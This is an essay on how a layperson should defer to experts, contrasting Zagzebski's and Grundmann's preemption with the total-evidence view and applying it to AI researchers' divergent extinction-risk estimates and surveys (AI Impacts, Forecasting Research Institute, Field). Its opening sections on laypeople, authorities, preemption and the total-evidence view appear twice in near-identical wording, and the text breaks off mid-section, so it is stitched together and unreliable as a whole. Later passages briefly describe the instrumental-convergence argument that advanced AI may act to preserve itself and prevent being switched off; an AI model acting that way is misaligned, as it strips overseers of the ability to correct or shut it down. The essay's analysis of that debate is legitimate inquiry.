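# Deferring to experts who disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe

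## Two views of how a layperson should use an expert's word

Deferring to an expert means believing something because the expert believes it. Nearly everyone does this about medicine, engineering and the age of the universe, but epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief) disagree about how far it should go. Their disagreement bears on the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Suppose someone with no training in the field asks two respected AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction. One says the risk is negligible, and the other says the odds are about even. She cannot check the reasoning behind either answer. Researchers' actual estimates differ even more widely, from near zero to near certainty.

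What a layperson should believe depends partly on how an expert's word affects her other reasons, which is easier to work out for one expert than for two. Defenders of preemption hold that the expert's belief replaces her own thinking about the question. Defenders of the total-evidence view hold that she should weigh the expert's belief together with her own thinking.

### Laypeople, experts and authorities

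A layperson on a given question is someone who cannot competently assess the technical arguments that bear on it. A heart surgeon, for example, is a layperson about machine learning. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip distinguishes people who are merely less competent than an expert from people who are incompetent to judge the evidence, such as those who pore over climate data without the training to understand them. Worsnip thinks these people make a procedural mistake when they draw conclusions from the data, even if they reach the right answer. They are not irrational if they leave the data alone, because nobody has to draw conclusions from evidence they can't evaluate.

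Worsnip distinguishes two conceptions of expertise. On the status conception, an expert is someone with recognized training and standing in a field, while on the reliability conception, an expert must have a record of being right. Each raises a problem for the advice to defer to experts. People with status are easy to find, but some of them are misinformed, biased or lying. Reliable people deserve deference, but a layperson can check their record only if she has her own way of knowing the truth, in which case she would have little need for them.

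The person worth deferring to is an epistemic authority, someone whose belief on a given question is more likely to be right than what a given layperson would conclude alone. An authority doesn't have to be an expert. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, repeats an example of a grandmother who tells her grandchild how fish breathe. She is an authority for the child, though she is no zoologist. Experts can also fail to be authorities. A computer scientist may know exactly how to train a large model and be no better than a layperson at foreseeing what governments will do with it. Jäger adds that the difference in reliability has to be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Whether someone is an authority in this sense depends on how reliable the two people actually are, so a layperson can believe that she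 has found one and be wrong.

Experts on risk often state a credence where others would say yes or no. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher who thinks the odds of extinction are even has a credence of 0.5, and the one who thinks the risk is negligible might have a credence of 0.001.

A layperson has two kinds of reasons. Her own reasons concern the question itself, for instance the argument that engineers could simply switch off a dangerous system. The others concern the source, including the expert's track record, who pays the expert, and whether colleagues agree. The two accounts disagree about what she should do with her own reasons after hearing from an authority.

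### Preemption

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski put preemption at the centre of her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which argues that a self-governing person has grounds to believe some things on authority, including religious authority. On this thesis, as she restates it in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them". She took the idea from Joseph Raz's account of practical authority, in which a legitimate directive replaces the reasons a person would otherwise weigh in deciding what to do.

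Zagzebski holds that a layperson may accept an authority only if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work the matter out herself. A judgment is conscientious if she reaches it by using her faculties as well as she can to get at the truth. In Zagzebski's second version of the condition, the aim is a belief that will survive the layperson's own later reflection. The thinking left to the layperson under preemption is therefore about whom to believe.

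The condition is too weak on its own. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren imagines ignorant Al, who knows that he will very probably get a certain question wrong and that sophomore Sue is slightly less likely to get it wrong. Al meets the condition with respect to Sue, but her word hardly justifies him in believing anything. Zagzebski concedes in her book that an authority might be more likely than the layperson to get the truth and still not be very likely to get it. This matters for extinction risk because a researcher could easily know more than the public and still be guessing.

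The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Epistemic Authority* pairs preemption with the thesis that a layperson's reason to believe an authority does not depend on what the authority happens to believe. If the researcher who puts the risk at even odds had called it negligible, the layperson would have had the same reason to call it negligible.

On Zagzebski's view, a layperson can keep her own reasons in mind, but they no longer count towards what she should believe once she has an expert's verdict. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, compares those reasons to the look of an object under coloured light. Fred sees what appear to be red widgets, and then a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets still look red, but their look is no longer evidence of their colour, and looking again more carefully would not help. Philosophers call the colleague's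 remark an undercutting defeater, meaning information that breaks the link between evidence and the conclusion it seemed to support. Grundmann thinks an expert's verdict does the same to a layperson's own reasons.

Keren accepts preemption, though he rejects much of Zagzebski's argument for it, and he finds support for it in how people criticize one another. Someone who tells a friend to take the scientists' word for a claim cannot then scold her for failing to weigh all the evidence herself. Trusting a babysitter likewise involves seeing a reason not to install cameras around the house. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, so a person can relax her precautions considerably without abandoning them.

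### The total-evidence view

On the total-evidence view, an expert's belief is one piece of evidence, and the layperson should weigh it with everything else she has. Jennifer Lackey is among the view's best-known defenders. Expert testimony may far outweigh the layperson's own reasons, but those reasons always count for something. The view is less definite than preemption. Jäger extends preemption from plain belief to credence, which gives the layperson a simple instruction to adopt the authority's credence and treat the fact that the authority holds it as her only reason. The total-evidence view rules out discarding her other reasons but doesn't settle how much weight they should get. The dispute continues, and Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what duties toward better-informed people would remain if philosophers gave up preemption.

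The two accounts have much the same implications for a layperson with no thoughts of her own on a question, but they differ when she has what seems to her a strong argument against the expert. Suppose she has consulted only the researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 0.5. Her own credence was 0.02 because of the argument about the off switch, which has survived every objection her friends could find. Under preemption, she moves to 0.5 and gives the argument no weight, however good it seems. On the total-evidence view, the argument still counts as evidence, and she may end up well below 0.5 if she is right to give it much weight.

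Grundmann uses the case of Sara to explain why the argument should drop out. Sara is a pupil who learns from her teacher that, according to Einstein, two events are not always simply simultaneous or not simultaneous. All her everyday experience counts against this. If she weighs that experience alongside Einstein's verdict, her credence will differ at least slightly from his. But she has every reason to think that Einstein has already considered what she knows and weighed it more skilfully. Any departure from his view is therefore most likely a mistake. She may have counted something he had already counted, relied on something he would know to be irrelevant, or weighed the evidence badly.

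According to Grundmann, this reasoning holds only if Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacks, that his verdict rests on considerations from outside physics, or that the same evidence rationally permits more than one answer. Grundmann regards exceptions as untypical, which seems fair for relativity. They seem less unusual for AI risk, because an estimate of extinction risk draws on guesses about firms and armies as well as on computer science, and reasonable people may read thin evidence differently.

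Whether authorities really have considered everything the layperson knows is, I think one can fairly say, the crux of the single-expert case.

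## Two views of how a layperson should use an expert's word

To defer to an expert is to believe something because the expert believes it. Nearly everyone does this about medicine, engineering and the age of the universe, but epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief) disagree about how far it should go. Their disagreement affects how a layperson should judge the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Suppose a layperson asks two respected AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction. One says the risk is negligible, and the other says the odds are about even. Researchers' actual estimates range even more widely, from near zero to near certainty. The layperson cannot check the reasoning behind either answer.

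What a layperson should believe depends partly on how an expert's word affects her other reasons, and this is easier to work out for one expert than for two. Defenders of preemption hold that the expert's belief replaces her own thinking about the question, while defenders of the total-evidence view hold that she should weigh the two together.

### Laypeople, experts and authorities

A layperson on a given question is someone who cannot competently assess the technical arguments about it, however educated she is otherwise. A heart surgeon, for example, is a layperson about machine learning. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip distinguishes people who are merely less competent than an expert from people who cannot competently judge the evidence at all, such as those who pore over climate data without the training to make sense of them. Worsnip thinks people in the second group make a procedural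 mistake when they draw conclusions from the data, even if those conclusions are right. They are not irrational if they leave the data alone, because nobody has to draw conclusions from evidence she cannot evaluate.

Worsnip distinguishes two conceptions of expertise. On the status conception, an expert is someone with recognized training and standing in a field. On the reliability conception, an expert must have a record of being right. Each raises a problem for the advice to defer to experts. People with status are easy to find, but some of them are misinformed, biased or lying. Reliable people deserve deference, but a layperson can check their record only if she has her own way of knowing the truth, in which case she would have little need to defer to them.

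An epistemic authority, for a given layperson on a given question, is someone worth deferring to because their belief is more likely to be right than what she would conclude alone. Such a person need not be an expert. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, repeats an example of a grandmother who tells her grandchild how fish breathe. She is an authority for the child, though she is not a zoologist. Expertise also doesn't make someone an authority on every related question. A computer scientist may know exactly how to train a large model and be no better than a layperson at predicting what governments will do with it. Jäger adds that the difference in reliability has to be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Whether someone is an authority in this sense depends on how reliable the two people actually are,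 so a layperson can wrongly believe she has found one.

Experts on risk often state a credence where others would say yes or no. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher who thinks extinction is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in it, and the one who thinks the risk is negligible might have one of 0.001.

A layperson has two kinds of reasons. Her own reasons concern the question itself, such as the argument that engineers could simply switch a dangerous system off. Other reasons concern the source, such as the expert's track record, who pays the expert, and whether colleagues agree. The two views disagree about what she should do with her own reasons once an expert has given an opinion.

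### Preemption

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that a self-governing person has grounds to believe some things on authority, including religious teaching. Preemption is central to the book. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) explains it as the view that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it that "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them". She took the idea from Joseph Raz's account of practical authority, in which a legitimate directive replaces the reasons a person would otherwise weigh in deciding what to do.

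Under preemption, the layperson must still think about whom to believe. Zagzebski's condition for accepting an authority is that the layperson conscientiously judges that she is more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work the matter out herself. A judgment is conscientious if she reaches it by using her faculties as well as she can to get at the truth. Zagzebski also gives a second version of the condition, in which the aim is a belief that will survive the layperson's own later reflection.

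On its own the condition is too weak. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren imagines Al, who knows that he will very probably get a certain question wrong and that Sue, a sophomore, is only slightly less likely to get it wrong. Al meets the condition with respect to Sue, but her word hardly justifies him in believing what she says. Zagzebski concedes in her book that an authority might be more likely than the layperson to be right and still not very likely to be right. This matters for extinction risk, because a researcher could easily know more about it than the public and still be guessing.

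The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Epistemic Authority* pairs preemption with the thesis that a layperson's reason to believe an authority does not depend on what the authority happens to believe. If the researcher who puts the risk at even odds had called it negligible, the layperson would have had the same reason to believe that instead.

Zagzebski thinks a layperson can keep her own reasons in mind but should not use them to decide what to believe. Grundmann illustrates this with an example in *Preemptive Authority*. Fred sees widgets that look red, and then a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets still look red, but their look is no longer evidence of their colour, and looking harder would not help. Philosophers call the colleague's remark an undercutting defeater, meaning information that breaks the link between some evidence and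 the conclusion it seemed to support. Grundmann thinks an expert's verdict does the same to a layperson's own reasons.

Keren accepts preemption but rejects much of Zagzebski's argument for it. He defends it by looking at how people criticize one another. Someone who tells a friend to take the scientists' word for a claim cannot then scold her for failing to weigh all the evidence herself. He also argues that trusting a babysitter involves seeing a reason not to install cameras around the house. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, so a person can be much less vigilant without giving up vigilance entirely.

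### The total-evidence view

On the total-evidence view, an expert's belief is one piece of evidence, and the layperson should weigh it with everything else she has. Jennifer Lackey is among the view's best-known defenders. Expert testimony may still far outweigh the rest of the layperson's evidence. The view is less definite than preemption, which Jäger extends from plain belief to credence. On his account, the layperson should adopt the authority's credence, and her only reason for it should be that the authority holds it. On the total-evidence view, she must not discard her own reasons, but the view doesn't specify how much they weigh. The dispute is still unresolved. In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) asks what duties toward better-informed people would remain if philosophers gave up preemption.

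For a layperson who has no thoughts of her own on a question, the two accounts lead to much the same conclusion. They differ when she has what looks to her like a strong argument against the expert. Suppose she has consulted only the researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 0.5, and she is attached to the argument about the off switch. It has survived every objection her friends could find, and because of it her own credence was 0.02. Under preemption, she moves to 0.5 and gives the argument no weight, however good it seems. On the total-evidence view, the argument still counts, and she may end up well below 0.5 if it deserves much weight.

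Grundmann explains why a layperson should leave such an argument out with the case of Sara, a pupil who hears of Einstein's discovery that whether two events are simultaneous can depend on the frame of reference. All her everyday experience is evidence against this. If she weighs that experience alongside Einstein's verdict, her credence will differ at least slightly from his. But she has every reason to think that Einstein has already considered what she knows and weighed it with more skill, so any departure from his view is most likely a mistake. She may have double-counted evidence he had already considered, relied on something he would know to be irrelevant, or weighed the evidence badly.

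According to Grundmann, the reasoning holds only if Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacks, that his verdict rests on considerations from outside physics, or that the same evidence would rationally permit more than one answer. Grundmann regards exceptions as untypical, which seems fair for relativity, but they look less unusual for AI risk. An estimate of extinction risk draws on guesses about firms and armies as well as on computer science, and reasonable people may interpret limited evidence differently.

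Even in ordinary cases an authority may have missed something. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet on a different course. The instructor gave no reason and took off, and Bocheński followed. Jäger suspects that the trainee had good reasons for his plan and that the instructor had never considered them.

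Critics object to preemption most strongly when expert advice sounds absurd. If a doctor with an excellent record tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and the patient's own reasons have no weight, what entitles her to refuse? Zagzebski replies that the patient can withdraw her judgment that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann, who also defends preemption, objects that she cannot justify this with reasons that have no weight. He allows her to appeal only to considerations from outside the doctor's specialty, such as the dissent of other doctors, a plain error of logic or a conflict with another science. The disagreement matters to a reader who finds a researcher's estimate of an even chance of extinction preposterous. Zagzebski would let her stop treating the researcher as an authority for that reason if she is confident enough. Grundmann would not, and he points out that true scientific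 claims often sound preposterous to people without the training.

### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption is that it leads to better results. Raz made this argument about a man who is deciding whether to sell some shares and knows only that his adviser makes the right call more often than he does. Zagzebski applied it to belief. For example, suppose an expert answers 100 yes/no questions in their field and gets 90 right, while a layperson working alone gets 60 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one being wrong on a question doesn't change how likely the other is to be wrong. The expected counts are as follows.

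| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Expert wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

On a yes/no question, two people disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens here on 36 + 6 = 42 questions. The expert is right on 36 of those and the layperson on 6. A layperson who always sides with the expert therefore scores 90, which is 36 − 6 = 30 more than the 60 she would score by always siding with herself.

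If she compromises by siding with the expert on a share *s* of the disagreements, chosen without any clue as to who is right, she scores 54 + 36*s* + 6(1 − *s*), or 60 + 30*s*. Splitting the disagreements evenly gives her 75, and she reaches 90 only if she always sides with the expert (*s* = 1). Raz concluded that a person who gives the authority's judgment only some extra weight, enough to change his mind sometimes, will do worse than one who lets it settle the matter.

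One reply is that no sensible person would choose blindly when to override the expert. If the layperson could tell which 6 questions the expert gets wrong, she would score 96 and beat the expert. Lackey has suggested roughly this policy, on which a layperson should defer except when she is certain that the authority is mistaken.

Each override gains the layperson an answer if the expert is wrong and loses her one if the expert is right, so the policy helps only if more than half of her overrides fall among the 6 cases where the expert is wrong. The expert is right in the other 36, which puts the starting odds at 6 to 1 against her, so she must be more than six times as likely to feel certain when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. If she feels certain in 4 of the 6 and only 3 of the 36, she gains four answers, loses three and finishes on 91. If she feels certain in 4 of the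 6 and 12 of the 36, she finishes on 82, even though her certainty is still a sign that she knows something.

Preemptionists answer that a layperson usually cannot meet this standard. She is by definition unable to assess the technical arguments, and her certainty comes from the same thinking that leads her to get 40 questions in 100 wrong. If she could identify the expert's errors, she would be the better judge of those questions, and the expert would not be an authority for her on them. Worsnip adds, in support of strong deference, that people tend to be overconfident in their own judgment, so they may do better with a rule that allows no exceptions.

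This answer is right about what is usually the case. Some checks require no expertise. In Jäger's example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye on a certain evening, and a layperson who sees no comet in a clear sky that evening has caught an error without knowing any astronomy. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, so a layperson who overrides the expert has only the apparent strength of her argument to go on.

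Another objection, from Keren, is that the man with the shares must either sell or keep them, but a believer can also suspend judgment. Suppose the layperson believes the expert where the two of them agree and suspends judgment on all 42 disagreements. She then holds 54 true beliefs and 4 false ones, while someone who always defers holds 90 and 10. The layperson makes fewer errors than the expert but misses 36 truths. If a true belief counts +1, a false one −*k* and suspension 0, then deferring on the disagreements is worth 36 − 6*k*, and suspension does better only when *k* is above 6. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that the layperson should do the same when that happens. Beyond this, she says, someone who hates falsehood more than she loves truth may reasonably withhold belief more often. In this example, such a person would do better to suspend judgment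 on all the disagreements only if she considered a false belief more than six times as bad as a true one is good.

The table supports preemption less well when the layperson wants a credence rather than a verdict. When she and the expert agree, the expert is right on 54 questions out of 58, or 93%. When they disagree, the expert is right on 36 out of 42, or 86%. A layperson who always sets her credence in the expert's answer at 0.9 ignores the evidence of her own conclusion. Jäger reports a general argument of this form by Katherine Dormandy, who holds that an authority's belief together with a further good reason can support a claim better than the authority's belief alone. The added support depends on the layperson's judgment being independent of the expert's. If the expert had already absorbed everything behind the layperson's answer, as Grundmann supposes, her agreement would add nothing,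 and the expert would be right 90% of the time whether or not she agreed.

With an expert this good, the layperson loses very little by ignoring her own answer. One common measure of inaccuracy is the average squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. It is 0.090 for the layperson who always says 0.9 and about 0.089 for the one who uses 0.93 and 0.86. The loss grows as the expert's advantage shrinks. If the expert is right on only 70 of the 100 questions, the credences of 0.93 and 0.86 become 0.78 and 0.61, and a layperson who ignored her own answer would discard a good deal of information. The track-record argument therefore strongly supports taking the expert's side on a yes/no question, but gives weaker support for giving one's own reasons no weight, especially where the expert's superiority is modest or unproven.

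All of these calculations assume that there is one expert, or that there are several who agree. Worsnip observes that a layperson more often faces either a general consensus or extensive disagreement than a lone expert opinion. If a second expert is also right on 90 of the 100 questions, and the two give opposite answers to one of them, the rule "side with the expert" doesn't settle that question. The reader who asked two researchers about extinction is in that position, since one's credence is 0.001 and the other's is 0.5.

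## How far apart AI researchers' estimates are, and why

Prominent AI researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI ("P(doom)" in the field's slang) range from effectively zero to 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, for the low estimate and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the high one. Surveys better show how opinion is spread between these extremes, but surveyors have asked different groups different questions, so a layperson has to read the questions before comparing the answers.

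### Three surveys

The research group AI Impacts has been polling authors from leading AI conferences since 2016, and its latest results appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of a standing panel of AI experts. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures working on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed upcoming attendees.

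| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Period and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors of AI papers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No time limit | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
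| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |

AI Impacts published its figures in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six major venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

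The question in the table asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question in the previous round, in 2023. The mean in the newer round was 18.3%, well above the median because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

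Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the expert panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe under different rates of AI progress. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert gave a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 1% chance by 2050. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks, and the figures were 1% and 5%. An overall estimate would also depend on how likely each scenario is.

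Respondents at the summit were more worried and more divided. Their mean estimate was 34%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine of the 59 respondents answered 70% or more.

### Public statements in 2026

Some of the highest estimates come from individuals, and several researchers made theirs public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that current models pose a low risk, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10%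 Odds*. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which he thinks could arise once AI systems improve themselves.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC the same week that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Two higher figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not agree to slow down.

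LeCun remains the best-known researcher at the low end. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (November 2026) cited his view that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He thinks the greatest danger is that a few organizations will control the AI systems through which everyone gets information. He gave no probability of takeover there, so the closest thing to an estimate is the "effectively zero" that Field attributes to him.

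### How much of the disagreement is only apparent

These people are estimating different outcomes. Hubinger, Hinton and Irving were talking about human extinction. AI Impacts and the summit organizers also counted disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 40% likely, and that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, could answer "40%" when the question includes disempowerment and "10%" when it covers only extinction.

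Estimates of broader catastrophes are easily retold as estimates of extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median view in the AI Impacts survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The respondents had given 10% to a broader outcome, which includes futures where nobody dies. In September, Paul Christiano also warned of something other than extinction, a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

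Estimates are much higher for less extreme outcomes. The expert panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, "catastrophic" covers outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. A reported 10% risk of AI catastrophe could therefore refer to human extinction or to an expensive cyberattack.

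Time horizons matter just as much. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while the panel's 10% under rapid progress covers the 74 years to 2100. If the risk is the same every year, a total risk *p* over *n* years implies an annual risk *h*, where (1 − *h*)ⁿ = 1 − *p*. Ten percent over ten years is about 1.05% a year, while 10% over 74 years is about 0.14%, roughly a seventh as much. At 1.05% a year, the total risk by 2100 would be 54%.

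Assuming that the danger is constant over time is crude. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and thinks that humanity will either lose control then or be fairly safe afterwards, could give almost the same probability for 2036 as for 2100. Even so, a figure without a date, like Irving's, is hard to compare with one that has a date. Journalists sometimes change the date. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens ten years to three or four.

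Many estimates are also conditional. Williams assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so he could still consider extinction unlikely if he expected regulation and a slowdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build it.

The panel's forecasts illustrate how much such assumptions could matter. Two people could both accept its medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and ignore everything in between. If one thinks slow progress is 90% likely, that person's overall estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. If the other thinks rapid progress is 90% likely, that person's estimate is 9.2%. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than three because they disagree about the speed of AI development, even though they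 agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

### Question wording and self-selection

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098. The two questions are not identical, but AI Impacts says it is unclear why the answers are 56 years apart.

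The differences on extinction are smaller but still awkward. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents a question about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, and others a question about the same outcome from human failure to control advanced AI. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more probable, but its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Answers like these are probably rough impressions, and a layperson shouldn't make much of the difference between 5% and 10%.

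Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. People who believe that AI might end humanity are more likely to make a career of preventing it, and more likely to be invited to a summit on the subject. The summit survey's organizers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards concern for this reason. Its median of 25% is useful for estimating what people in that community think, but much less useful for estimating what AI researchers in general think.

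Self-selection can also affect surveys of the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject. They answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2% in 2023. The study attributes the difference partly to who chose to come. Other possible causes are the added word "unimpeded" in the question, the use of ranges as answers, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

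### An objection to the AI Impacts questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey. He objected that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear doom. Some questions also assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at everything, which not all researchers accept. If others refused for the same reason, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. The questions might also lead respondents to take extinction more seriously than they otherwise would.

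Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers criticisms of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with data from 2023. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Grace also calculates that the medians would still have been 5% if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least concerned.

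Grace's best evidence against self-selection comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so worried activists in the sample cannot explain the result. But if people who have thought little about the question give the same answer as everyone else, the median may not reflect much expertise. Years of publishing on image recognition don't obviously make someone an authority on human extinction. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She thinks they matter because they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

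The objection about leading questions is harder to dismiss, because every version of AI Impacts' question mentioned extinction. The median was 5% or 10% for each wording, but the comparison cannot rule out that mentioning extinction raises the estimates. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. This suggests that many researchers would not have brought up extinction if nobody had asked. It is still consistent with AI Impacts' results, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about misinformation, which 83% of AI Impacts' respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern.

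### Why researchers still disagree

Differences in definition and wording don't explain all of the disagreement. Respondents to the same survey question at the summit still gave estimates from 5% to 95%. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the probability between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

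To find out what explains such differences, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

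Their answers formed two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Others see advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Experts also disagree about the off-switch argument that the layperson in the previous section found so convincing. In Field's sample, 35% agreed with it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.

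The safety researchers reject it mainly because of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. A system will fail at almost any task if someone switches it off before it finishes, so it has a reason to prevent that. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. A third said the same about the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The respondents who knew least about these concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

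One explanation is that many sceptics have never heard the arguments and would worry more if they had. Field leans towards this view and recommends that safety researchers start by teaching the basic concepts. But the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, while those who found the arguments weak early on may not have bothered to learn the vocabulary. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a layperson who wants to defer to whoever knows more would have to decide which kind of knowledge is relevant.

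The survey is also small, and its sample of safety researchers is the weakest part. Most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, with which Field was affiliated. The sample included about ten people at most, and every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. The figures for familiarity are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results imply that 37% knew at least a little about it. Because Field measured agreement with statements, the results can't show how much of the difference between estimates of, say, 1% and 50% comes from unfamiliarity.

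### Worried and sceptical forecasters in discussion

If people disagreed mainly because they were unfamiliar with one another's arguments, studying those arguments should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023, and published the results in 2024, through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants disagreed about AI risk. Those who were worried all had expertise in AI or existential risk. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding records on forecasting questions that resolve within a few years.

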